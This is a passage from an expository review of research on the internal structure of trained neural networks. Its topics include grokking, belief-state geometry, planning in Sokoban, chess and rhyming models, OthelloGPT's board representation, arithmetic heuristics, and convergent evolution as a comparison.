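where each $k$ sets how many times the hand goes round as the numbers run from 0 to 113. Each cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With $k = 1$ alone, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, so the network could easily confuse the two. The trained network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

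The researchers confirmed this by altering the network's activity. When they removed the five frequencies, the network could no longer do the task, and when they removed the others, it did slightly better. They also found that the change was less sudden than it looked. The general procedure developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped only when training removed the memorised part.

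Weight decay, a small penalty that pulls every weight towards zero, helps to explain why the network keeps changing after it has fitted all its examples. The memorised answers and the general procedure both give a very low loss on the training problems, but the procedure can do so with smaller weights. In the matrix model, a similar penalty favoured the tangled matrix over the modular one, but here weight decay favours organisation because the alternative is a long list of separate answers.

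Networks can also generalise without weight decay. In the experiments by Sheppard and colleagues, all eight networks trained without it eventually generalised, but they took a median of 1,255,000 steps, compared with 98,000 for networks trained with it. Some other tendency in gradient descent, perhaps simplicity bias, must also favour the general solution.

Grokking is the best evidence that gradient descent can replace a lookup table with a procedure even when both fit the training data. But one exact rule covers every problem in this task, which is rarely true of everyday tasks. Other networks solve the same arithmetic with different algorithms. The procedure is also compact but not modular, since its calculations are spread over many neurons.

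### How many tasks are enough

In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues measured how varied training has to be before a network stops relying on a list of the tasks it has seen. They gave transformers a few examples of inputs and outputs related by a hidden rule, and had them predict the output for a new input. Each input consisted of eight numbers, and the output was a weighted sum of those numbers plus some noise. Each set of eight weights counted as one task.

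They compared the networks' predictions with those of two ideal predictors. One has the exact list of training tasks and assumes the current task is on it. The other assumes only that the task's weights are random numbers from a bell curve. Suppose each task had just one weight, the training tasks were multiplying by 1 and multiplying by 3, and the new examples suggested multiplying by 5. The predictor with the list would multiply by 3, the closest task on the list, while the other would multiply by a number near 5.

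Networks trained on few tasks behaved like the predictor with the list, and networks trained on many behaved like the general one. In the main set-up, the change came between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (about 16,000 and 33,000). With further training, networks below this threshold behaved more like the predictor with the list, and those above it behaved more like the general one. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold.

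Training performance alone can't explain why networks above the threshold learned the general rule. The predictor with the list always does best on the training tasks, however many there are, so these networks did slightly worse in training than they could have. They did much better on new tasks, but training did not measure that. The general rule must therefore have come from limits on what the networks could store, as in the argument that a table eventually becomes too large, or from the way gradient descent searches.

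In 2025 Liam Carroll and colleagues showed that the outcome also depends on how long training lasts. With an intermediate number of tasks, their networks first behaved like the general predictor and later moved towards the list. Using the trade-off between loss and complexity from singular learning theory, they argued that the general predictor is simpler, but that the list eventually replaces it because the list fits the training tasks better. This is the opposite order from grokking, in which memorisation comes first, so more training doesn't always make a network more general. Both studies classified networks mainly by their predictions, so they are weaker evidence about internal structure than Nanda's experiments.

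### Belief states in a transformer

In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues tested a more specific prediction about what a network stores. They generated sequences of letters with hidden Markov processes, which move at random between hidden states and produce a letter at each step. The belief state here is the probability of each hidden state, given the letters so far.

Suppose a machine has three states, each of which prints its own letter 80% of the time and each of the other two letters 10% of the time. An observer who starts with equal probabilities for the three states should, after seeing the first state's letter, assign them probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. If the second state's letter comes next and the machine has not changed state, the probabilities become 47%, 47% and 6%. Each such set of probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state.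 For the process that Shai and colleagues used, the points for all possible sequences form an intricate fractal, so theory predicts a detailed shape to look for.

They trained a transformer only to predict the next letter and recorded its internal activity after many different sequences. To read the three probabilities from that activity, they trained a linear probe, which multiplies each activity value by a fixed number and adds up the results. The plotted readings formed the fractal, which became sharper as the transformer trained.

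This alone doesn't show that the network stored more than it needed for the next letter. In the three-state process, different beliefs always give different chances for the next letter, so a network that stored only those chances would contain the same information. The researchers tried another process, which prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. The first bit doesn't change the chances for the second, but the network has to remember it to predict the third. The probe could distinguish beliefs that give the same chances for the next bit, although the information was spread over several layers instead of being in the last one.

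The result agrees with Nayebi's theorem that memory must distinguish histories that call for different predictions. It also goes beyond the theorem, which doesn't require a network's beliefs to be arranged so that a linear probe can read them. However, a probe shows only that the information is present. The researchers also knew which process had generated the data, whereas nobody has such an exact description of the process that generates human text.

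Two studies extended this work in 2025. Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues studied how transformers calculate beliefs while processing all the letters in parallel, instead of updating a belief one letter at a time. They showed that attention, which combines information from earlier positions, performs a restricted version of the update, and they predicted the resulting shapes in the network's activity. Paul Riechers and colleagues found similar belief geometry in both transformers and recurrent networks. Some of the processes they used can be described compactly only with the mathematics of quantum states, and the networks' activity matched that description.

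### The same picture from two networks

A network can also perform a task well while its internal structure is disordered. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that draw the same picture but came from different kinds of search. One set came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more favourites, and the program produced mutated offspring for the next round. The networks started small and gained neurons over many generations.

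One of these networks produces an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network to a standard layered form that computes the same function. They then gave a second network the same layout and random starting weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce every pixel, after which the two images looked identical.

Since the only input is a position, the researchers could also display each neuron's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation", fractured because separate pieces of the network do what one piece could do for both sides of the skull, and entangled because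 features that should be independent affect each other.

To test whether this matters, the researchers varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. They found the same contrast with two other pictures, and also when they changed many weights at once in random directions. Trained networks with a more standard type of neuron were also fractured. The paper shows results chosen to be typical while presenting both networks at their best, and the researchers published the complete set. They judged the difference by eye, but it is large.

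The experiment proves that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internal structure. It is weaker evidence that gradient descent generally produces disorder, because the trained network had only one picture to learn and saw every pixel of it. With no other skulls to draw, it could draw the left and right sides separately without losing accuracy. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on many skulls, but acknowledge that this might either unify its parts or produce more fracture.

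The two networks also had very different histories. Picbreeder's users chose among pictures drawn by mutated networks. If most mutations had wrecked a picture, users would have had little to choose from among its offspring, so their choices favoured networks in which changing a weight produces an interesting new picture. The test measures nearly the same property. Gradient descent trained the other network only to produce the right colours. The skull's ancestors were also symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so the final Picbreeder network inherited its symmetry.

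These differences may matter more than the difference between mutation and gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study that gave Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm a fixed picture as its target. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues note in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) that evolution towards a single target fails on Picbreeder images, while gradient descent on a fixed layout reproduces them well. They reran Picbreeder with AI models in place of users and got less varied pictures. They did not try to reproduce the organised networks, so it is still unknown whether open-ended choice by AI models would produce them.

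### Can gradient descent avoid fracture?

Two groups have since tried to get organised picture networks from gradient descent. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained the weights on its connections. Some neurons then showed symmetrical patterns. The researchers also pruned dense networks in repeated rounds. In each round, they looked for pairs of neurons in the same layer with very similar activity, removed one neuron from each pair, and retrained the network. One network went from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons showed clearer, more symmetrical patterns.

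The researchers measured organisation by changing each remaining weight slightly and asking an AI model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. With the same number of weights left, networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero on all three test pictures, while networks pruned by removing similar neurons scored above zero. The number of layers that gave the highest score differed between pictures. The measure is imperfect because it would count a weight that does nothing as organised.

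Do and colleagues' theoretical explanation is less convincing. They argue that at the best width and depth, nearly all networks that fit the picture are organised, so gradient descent has to find one. But for a picture with four components that each take two inputs, their formulas give a best width of 8 and a best depth of 3, and at that size at most about 1 in 10,000 of the networks that fit the picture are organised.

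Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original skull paper, kept the layout and changed the loss. They trained a small second network to compress the main network's activity into a few numbers and reconstruct it. The main network had to draw the picture while keeping the reconstruction error low, which favours regular patterns. The second network learned only from the activity it already reconstructed best, so that it would not adapt to irregular patterns.

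In successful runs on a butterfly picture, more neurons had symmetrical patterns, and some showed the butterfly's outline. However, the results varied with the random starting weights, and the main network drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The researchers again judged the patterns by eye.

They also tested the method on grokking. Combined with weight decay, the best version reduced the median time to generalise from 98,000 steps to 8,000. Without weight decay, it reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight networks failed to generalise within the 4,000,000 steps allowed. Another version without weight decay succeeded in only one of eight runs. These figures count training steps, and each step takes more computation with this method because there are two networks.

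Some of the speed-up may not depend on a learned standard of regularity. With weight decay, two versions of the method still reduced the median to 33,000 and 41,000 steps when the second network kept its random starting weights. Forcing activity through a few numbers may be enough to discourage a network from learning a separate solution for every problem.

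## What has been found inside trained agents and language models

Researchers have also examined networks whose developers cared only about performance, including a puzzle-solving agent, a chess engine and a commercial language model. Some of these networks form plans or keep a record of a game's state. Others do arithmetic or give directions by combining many partial rules. The strength of the evidence varies, because showing that a network contains information is much easier than showing that the network uses it.

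### Reading activity and changing it

Suppose a neural network controls the grid robot, and a probe can read from its activity whether there is a wall to the east. This doesn't prove the network uses that information to choose a route. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, although the task requires no planning. To check that a probe isn't working out the answer itself, researchers train a second probe on the raw input, or on a network with random weights, and see how much worse it does.

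To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers need a causal intervention. For example, they could alter the network's activity so that the probe detects a wall where there is none, then see whether the robot takes a detour. Common methods are to set part of the activity to zero (ablation), copy in activity from a different input (patching), or add a pattern that represents a particular concept (steering). Almost any large change will disrupt a network, so its behaviour has to change in the way researchers would expect from the activity's supposed meaning, and random changes of the same size should have less effect.

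The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports growing evidence of this kind for language models' world models, but sparse evidence for their self-knowledge and their understanding of other minds.

### A planner in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a type of network that can process its internal activity several times before each move. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, which means they didn't give it a world model or a planning procedure. It played so well that they argued it had learned to plan.

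Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC agent that pushed boxes onto targets. The agent had three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. One probe predicted whether the agent would step onto a given square later in the level, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off that square, and which way. Each probe used only one layer's 32 numbers for that square, but it did far better than a probe that used the board itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a path that turned out to be blocked.

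The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short route or a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for one direction at the start of the long route. These are the percentages of levels that the agent then solved by the long route:

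| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The researchers indicated only the first step of the long route, so the agent had to fill in the rest. The arrows that the probe read also changed to show the new route.

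Bush and colleagues also found that the agent's plan improved when they made it wait five steps before acting. After the wait, the plan that the probes read was a better prediction of what the agent later did. Early in training, the agent began to benefit from waiting at about the time the probes could first read its plans well.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied the same architecture on harder levels. A probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Six waiting steps raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%. The agent also gained time by sometimes walking in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these circles.

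Their results also show that an agent may make little use of information that a probe can read from its internal activity. A probe for the agent's own movements scored 72% on a standard measure of accuracy, but changing the activity it read produced the intended action only 7% of the time. For box movements, the figures were 86% and 49%.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. They identified 59 of these as storing the plan. For example, a high number in one channel means a box on that square will move right. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

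The weights between the channels extend a path by one square at a time, straight on or around a corner. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

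This agent forms a plan, revises it and acts on it, which is more than any of the theorems about behaviour guarantee. However, it doesn't have the separate world model that Wentworth hoped to prove agents have. The weights that extend a path also encode where a push will move a box, so it is hard to separate the modelling from the planning, as with Flint's hypothetical agent.

It is also debatable whether the agent searches, in the sense of comparing plans by how good they are. The 2024 study didn't find a value for each plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search. The 2025 study argues that the strengths of the competing paths act much like such values.

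### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the network, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White has to sacrifice a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

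If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position that strongly affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activity for one square from the changed position into the original one. Copying the activity for the square of the player's second move, in a middle layer, lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The most influential of the 61 unrelated squares would typically have reduced that 50% only to about 37%.

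A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs of the player's third move and fainter signs of the fourth. Cruz also found that disrupting the squares for one sequence of moves often made the network choose another, which suggests that it considers alternatives.

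The puzzles were unusually hard, so these results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. Unlike the Sokoban agent, the network was trained to match the moves preferred by an earlier network combined with a search program, so it had the results of search to imitate. The experiments show that gradient descent can fit some look-ahead into a single pass, but not that rewards for winning would be enough to produce it.

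### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, plans ahead when it writes rhyming lines. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so it could instead look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", units that often respond to a single recognisable thing, such as a particular word. They traced how these features affected one another, then tested their explanations by changing the activity of the original model.

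In one example, the first line of a couplet ended with "grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

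Hanna and Ameisen turned this into a stricter definition of planning. A model must contain something that causes it both to produce a particular later word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. For instance, a model about to call someone an accountant has to write "an" instead of "a". Among five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made it less likely to write "an".

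The Qwen models planned much less in couplets. Changing the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line made the larger models end the second line with a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the words of the original line did. The models had information about which sound to end on, but mostly didn't choose earlier words to lead to a particular final word.

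Other studies found similar differences between models. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui tested three model families at more than ten sizes. Using probes, they could decode the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But patching that activity showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on it. In *What's the plan?* (2026), steering at the line break changed the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no planning at the line break in models at least a hundred times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Learning to predict text can therefore lead a model to plan its rhymes, but many models rhyme without planning.

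### The board inside OthelloGPT

In the board game Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called OthelloGPT on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves with over 99% accuracy.

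Probes read the state of each square from OthelloGPT's internal activity with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. To test whether OthelloGPT used this record of the board to predict moves, the researchers altered the activity until the probe read one disc as having changed colour. OthelloGPT's predictions then matched the legal moves on the altered board with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activity alone. This worked even for positions that could never occur in a real game.

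The first successful probes were small neural networks, so they might have computed part of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) showed that a linear probe is enough. Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while OthelloGPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reported evidence that seven language models trained on the game represent the board.

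The 2024 forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* described the same network quite differently. It reported many neurons that each apply a narrow rule to a few squares. For example, a rule might be that a move is legal if the square is empty, the next square to the right holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) found that short rules of this kind accurately describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer.

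These descriptions are compatible. If each rule covers one line of trapped discs in one direction, the 60 squares on which a player can move require only 960 rules. A network with all of these rules and an accurate record of the board would never mistake an illegal move for a legal one. The rules also all use the same record. When the researchers changed one disc in it, the network's predictions changed for moves anywhere on the board that depended on that disc, which would not happen with a lookup table.

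### Arithmetic by many rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how language models do simple arithmetic, such as 226 − 68 = 158. They found that about 200 of the roughly 14,000 neurons in each of one model's later layers were enough to explain most of its accuracy. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern and makes certain answers more likely. One might respond when the answer is between 150 and 180, and another when a number in the question ends in 8. No single neuron calculates the answer, but their combined effect makes the correct answer the most likely. Disabling the neurons whose patterns fit a question reduced the model's accuracy much more than disabling the same number of other important neurons.

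Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division of work when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another group used what amounts to a memorised table to determine that the last digit was 5, since 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five is enough to pick out 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

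The model also used the memorised table for tasks other than sums. The same feature was active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement, and when it predicted the year of a journal volume from the volume's number. Replacing the feature changed the predicted year in the expected way. By contrast, Csordás and colleagues had found that small networks learned a separate adder for each pair of numbers. The language model may reuse its table because addition appears in far more contexts than it could learn separately.

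Such rules don't always amount to a correct method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studied how models decide which of two quantities is larger. A model that relies on the numbers and the units separately can easily make mistakes when the larger number has the smaller unit, as with 800 metres and 2 kilometres.

### An incoherent street map

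In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Almost 100% of the next turns the models predicted were legal. A probe read the current location from the activity of a model trained on shortest routes with about 91% accuracy. By the usual standards, that model seemed to have learned the street map.

The researchers then tested whether the model treated locations consistently. If two routes lead to the same junction and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. The model passed this test for only about 10% of the pairs of routes they tried. When they reconstructed the map implied by its directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over others. These errors made the model worse at handling detours. When the researchers forced a detour at 1% of turns, the share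 of journeys with valid directions fell from nearly 100% to about 67%.

A model trained on random journeys did better but still passed the consistency test for only about half of the pairs. There was a similar difference in Othello, where a model trained on random legal games treated positions consistently and one trained on championship games didn't. Expert players and drivers on the shortest route avoid most of their options, so their records don't show what would happen after a strange move or a wrong turn. The theorems about capable agents would predict this result, since they require an agent to encode only the distinctions that its tasks test.

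### Orbits without forces

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force between bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. If the network had already represented this law, it should have needed few examples to learn the new task. Instead, its predictions of force were poor. The researchers used a program to find formulas that fitted these predictions, and it produced a different, physically meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems.

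This is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning the law that generated the data. It is weaker evidence that the network's method was disorganised. A planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. Representing the force would therefore do little to help a network predict positions, and the network could extend the orbits with a compact geometrical rule instead. The experiments tested how the network adapted to a new task and did not identify the mechanism it used for the old one.

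### When rules override an algorithm

A network can also contain an algorithm and rules that compete with it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, returned to the Leela network and worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 hard puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. The network solved 23,601 puzzles of the same kind.

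The look-ahead worked normally in the puzzles the network got wrong. The square of the player's second move was again unusually important, and a probe could still read that move with up to 79% accuracy. But 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favored safe moves. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats let it solve 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. It also made the network fail some puzzles it had solved before, so favoring safe moves is often useful.

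Finding an algorithm inside a network is therefore not enough to predict its behaviour. Classifying a whole network as either an algorithm or a set of heuristics also makes little sense. OthelloGPT applies many local rules to one shared record of the board, and Claude combines two partial methods to add numbers exactly. It is more useful to distinguish rules that together cover every case from rules that work only on cases like those in training. The taxi model's rules for giving directions worked only on cases like those in training, and neither its legal turns nor the accurate probe revealed this.

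### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Size alone doesn't seem to eliminate patchworks. Nikankin and colleagues found that even a model with 70 billion parameters did arithmetic by many rules. Larger Qwen models planned more often, but Hanna and Ameisen describe this planning as "piecemeal". One model planned its choice between "a" and "an" but hardly planned when writing couplets, for which it used a different mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning separately for each kind of task, starting with the common and easy ones.

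Hanna and Ameisen also give a reason to expect more planning from reinforcement learning. A model learning to predict existing text always continues from words someone else chose. Even if it would have written "a" before "accountant", the text already has "an", so its lack of foresight doesn't affect what follows. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words, and a poor early choice can spoil the result. The Sokoban agent was trained this way, in a game where many mistakes are irreversible, and its planner is the most completely described of those discussed here.

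However, Sokoban suits planning unusually well, and the DRC network's layout matches the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they do not settle whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. There is much less evidence on large language models trained by reinforcement learning. Hanna and Ameisen note that detailed studies of openly available models above 8 billion parameters are still rare, partly because researchers lack the tools for them.

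A patchwork may also be compatible with high ability. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reviews evidence that language models often reason about cause and effect less systematically than they would with a structured world model. For example, a model may apply a principle to one set of objects but not to another. The paper finds similar lapses in people, whose everyday reasoning many psychologists attribute to a structured world model.

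## Whether independent runs reach the same structure

Separate runs of evolution or training should produce agents with the same internal structure if selection determines that structure, and with different structures if accidents such as random mutations or starting weights determine it. Researchers can compare runs without first working out what each part does.

However, agreement is weaker evidence for selection than it seems, because runs are rarely independent. Suppose 50 networks learn to steer the grid robot, and all of them keep walls on the left. The task may favour this rule, but the networks may also have trained on the same few trips, or share an architecture that makes the rule easy to represent. Similarly, related species can share a structure because they inherited it from a common ancestor. The search process itself may also be biased, as it was towards symmetrical shapes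 in the tile experiment by Johnston and colleagues.

If independent runs reach different structures, selection may still have shaped them, since several structures may work equally well. Under Nayebi's convergence result, for example, near-perfect agents with minimal memories must distinguish the same histories, but they may use those distinctions in different computations.

### Camera eyes

Vertebrates and cephalopods such as squid and octopuses both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image on a sheet of light-sensitive cells called the retina. Their last common ancestor had no image-forming eye, according to *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, so the two groups evolved camera eyes separately.

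In a cephalopod's retina, light reaches the light-sensitive cells directly, but in a vertebrate's it first passes through several layers of other cells. A cephalopod's retina has one type of light-sensitive cell and some supporting cells, while a vertebrate's also contains neurons that process the signal before it reaches the brain. The need for a sharp image may explain why both eyes have a lens and a retina, but it doesn't determine which way the retina faces or where the processing happens.

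Animals that evolve vision don't always evolve a camera eye either. Yoshida and Ogura (2011) note in *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye* that other molluscs have mirror, pinhole or compound eyes. The nautilus, itself a cephalopod, has a pinhole eye with no lens.

Shared ancestry could still explain part of the resemblance. Versions of the same gene, Pax-6, control eye development in vertebrates and invertebrates, and some biologists have taken this as evidence that all eyes descend from a single prototype. But *Transcriptome Analysis of Nautilus and Pygmy Squid Developing Eye* points out that vertebrates and invertebrates detect light with different types of cell, which may have separate origins. *Developmental Principles* adds that a common ancestor may have evolved the relevant genes for some other purpose. In that case, the two groups would have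 evolved their eyes separately, using genes they had both inherited.

Eyes evolved at least nine times among jellyfish and their relatives. In *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes*, Picciani, Berger and colleagues (2025) studied three of these lineages and found that the genes active in eye-bearing tissue were mostly specific to each lineage. Similar organs can therefore develop from largely different genetic programs.

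### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from almost identical cells. Researchers have transferred them every day since to fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. The populations have the same ancestry and environment, so any lasting differences between them must have begun with chance events.

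All twelve populations made similar gains in fitness. But after about 31,500 generations, cells in one population evolved the ability to use citrate when oxygen was present. Their descendants took over the population and diversified. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that no other population had evolved this ability after 30 years.

One explanation is that citrate use requires an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time. Another is that it became possible only after earlier mutations that the other populations lacked. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by restarting evolution from frozen samples of the successful population. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples taken in the first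 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often. A single rare mutation would have been equally likely in early and late samples, so some earlier mutation must have made citrate use easier to evolve.

Biologists call the dependence of later evolutionary changes on earlier ones historical contingency. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that it depends on interactions between mutations. If each mutation had the same effect on fitness whatever came before it, earlier mutations would not change which later ones were beneficial. When one mutation helps only in the presence of another, a chance mutation early on can determine which mutations are beneficial thousands of generations later.

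The experiment also shows how easily researchers can miss a rare outcome if they use too few runs or end them too early. A researcher who had kept only five of the twelve populations, chosen at random, would have had a 58% chance of missing citrate use. A researcher who had stopped at 30,000 generations would not have seen it in any population.

### Different networks, different arithmetic

Comparing many runs is much easier with networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the work on grokking in clock arithmetic to other operations. In one task, the network received two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and had to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other.

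Chughtai and colleagues described an algorithm that works for every such operation. The network represents each input as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the result with every possible answer. Rearrangements have several basic matrix representations, and a network can use one or combine several. The angles in Nanda's clock network are a special case in which each frequency gives a different set of matrices.

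Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven operations, four times each, and reported the same algorithm in every network. But across 50 runs on the five-object task that differed only in their random seeds, the networks varied in how many representations they used, which ones, and the order in which they learned them. Most used two. The simplest representation consistently appeared first, and the largest never appeared. The researchers concluded that networks share general principles but not specific components.

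Some of this variation is what we would expect if selection favoured none of the alternatives. A clock of 113 numbers has 56 frequencies, which allow about 3.8 million sets of five. Renumbering the clock can turn any frequency into any other, so the task doesn't favour one over another. But on the five-object task, networks learned one representation more often than another of the same size that would have performed better for the same total weight, so the search was biased in ways that performance doesn't explain.

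Even the shared algorithm is disputed. Dashiell Stander and colleagues analysed networks trained on the same five-object task and concluded that the networks used a different method, which sorts the rearrangements into sets.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can use different algorithms even for addition. They trained small transformers to add on a clock of 59 numbers. Some used the method Nanda had found, called the Clock, which adds two angles. Others used the Pizza, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 3, of 12 and 4, and of 10 and 6 lie on the line through 2 and 8, and each pair adds up to 4. Each sum has its own line, so the line closest to the midpoint gives the answer.

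This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 11 and 5 and the midpoint of 12 and 6 are both at the centre, although the answers are 4 and 6. The score that the Pizza gives to each possible answer $c$ has the same weakness:

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers. The Clock's score has only the second factor. The first factor shrinks to zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle, so the network cannot tell the answers apart. The networks compensated by arranging the numbers on several circles in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another. In one network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles gave 91.4%.

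The architecture strongly affected which method a network learned. The Clock multiplies quantities, which a transformer can do with attention, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which the other layers compute easily. Networks switched from the Clock to the Pizza as attention was weakened, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Many networks fitted neither description well. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in clean circles.

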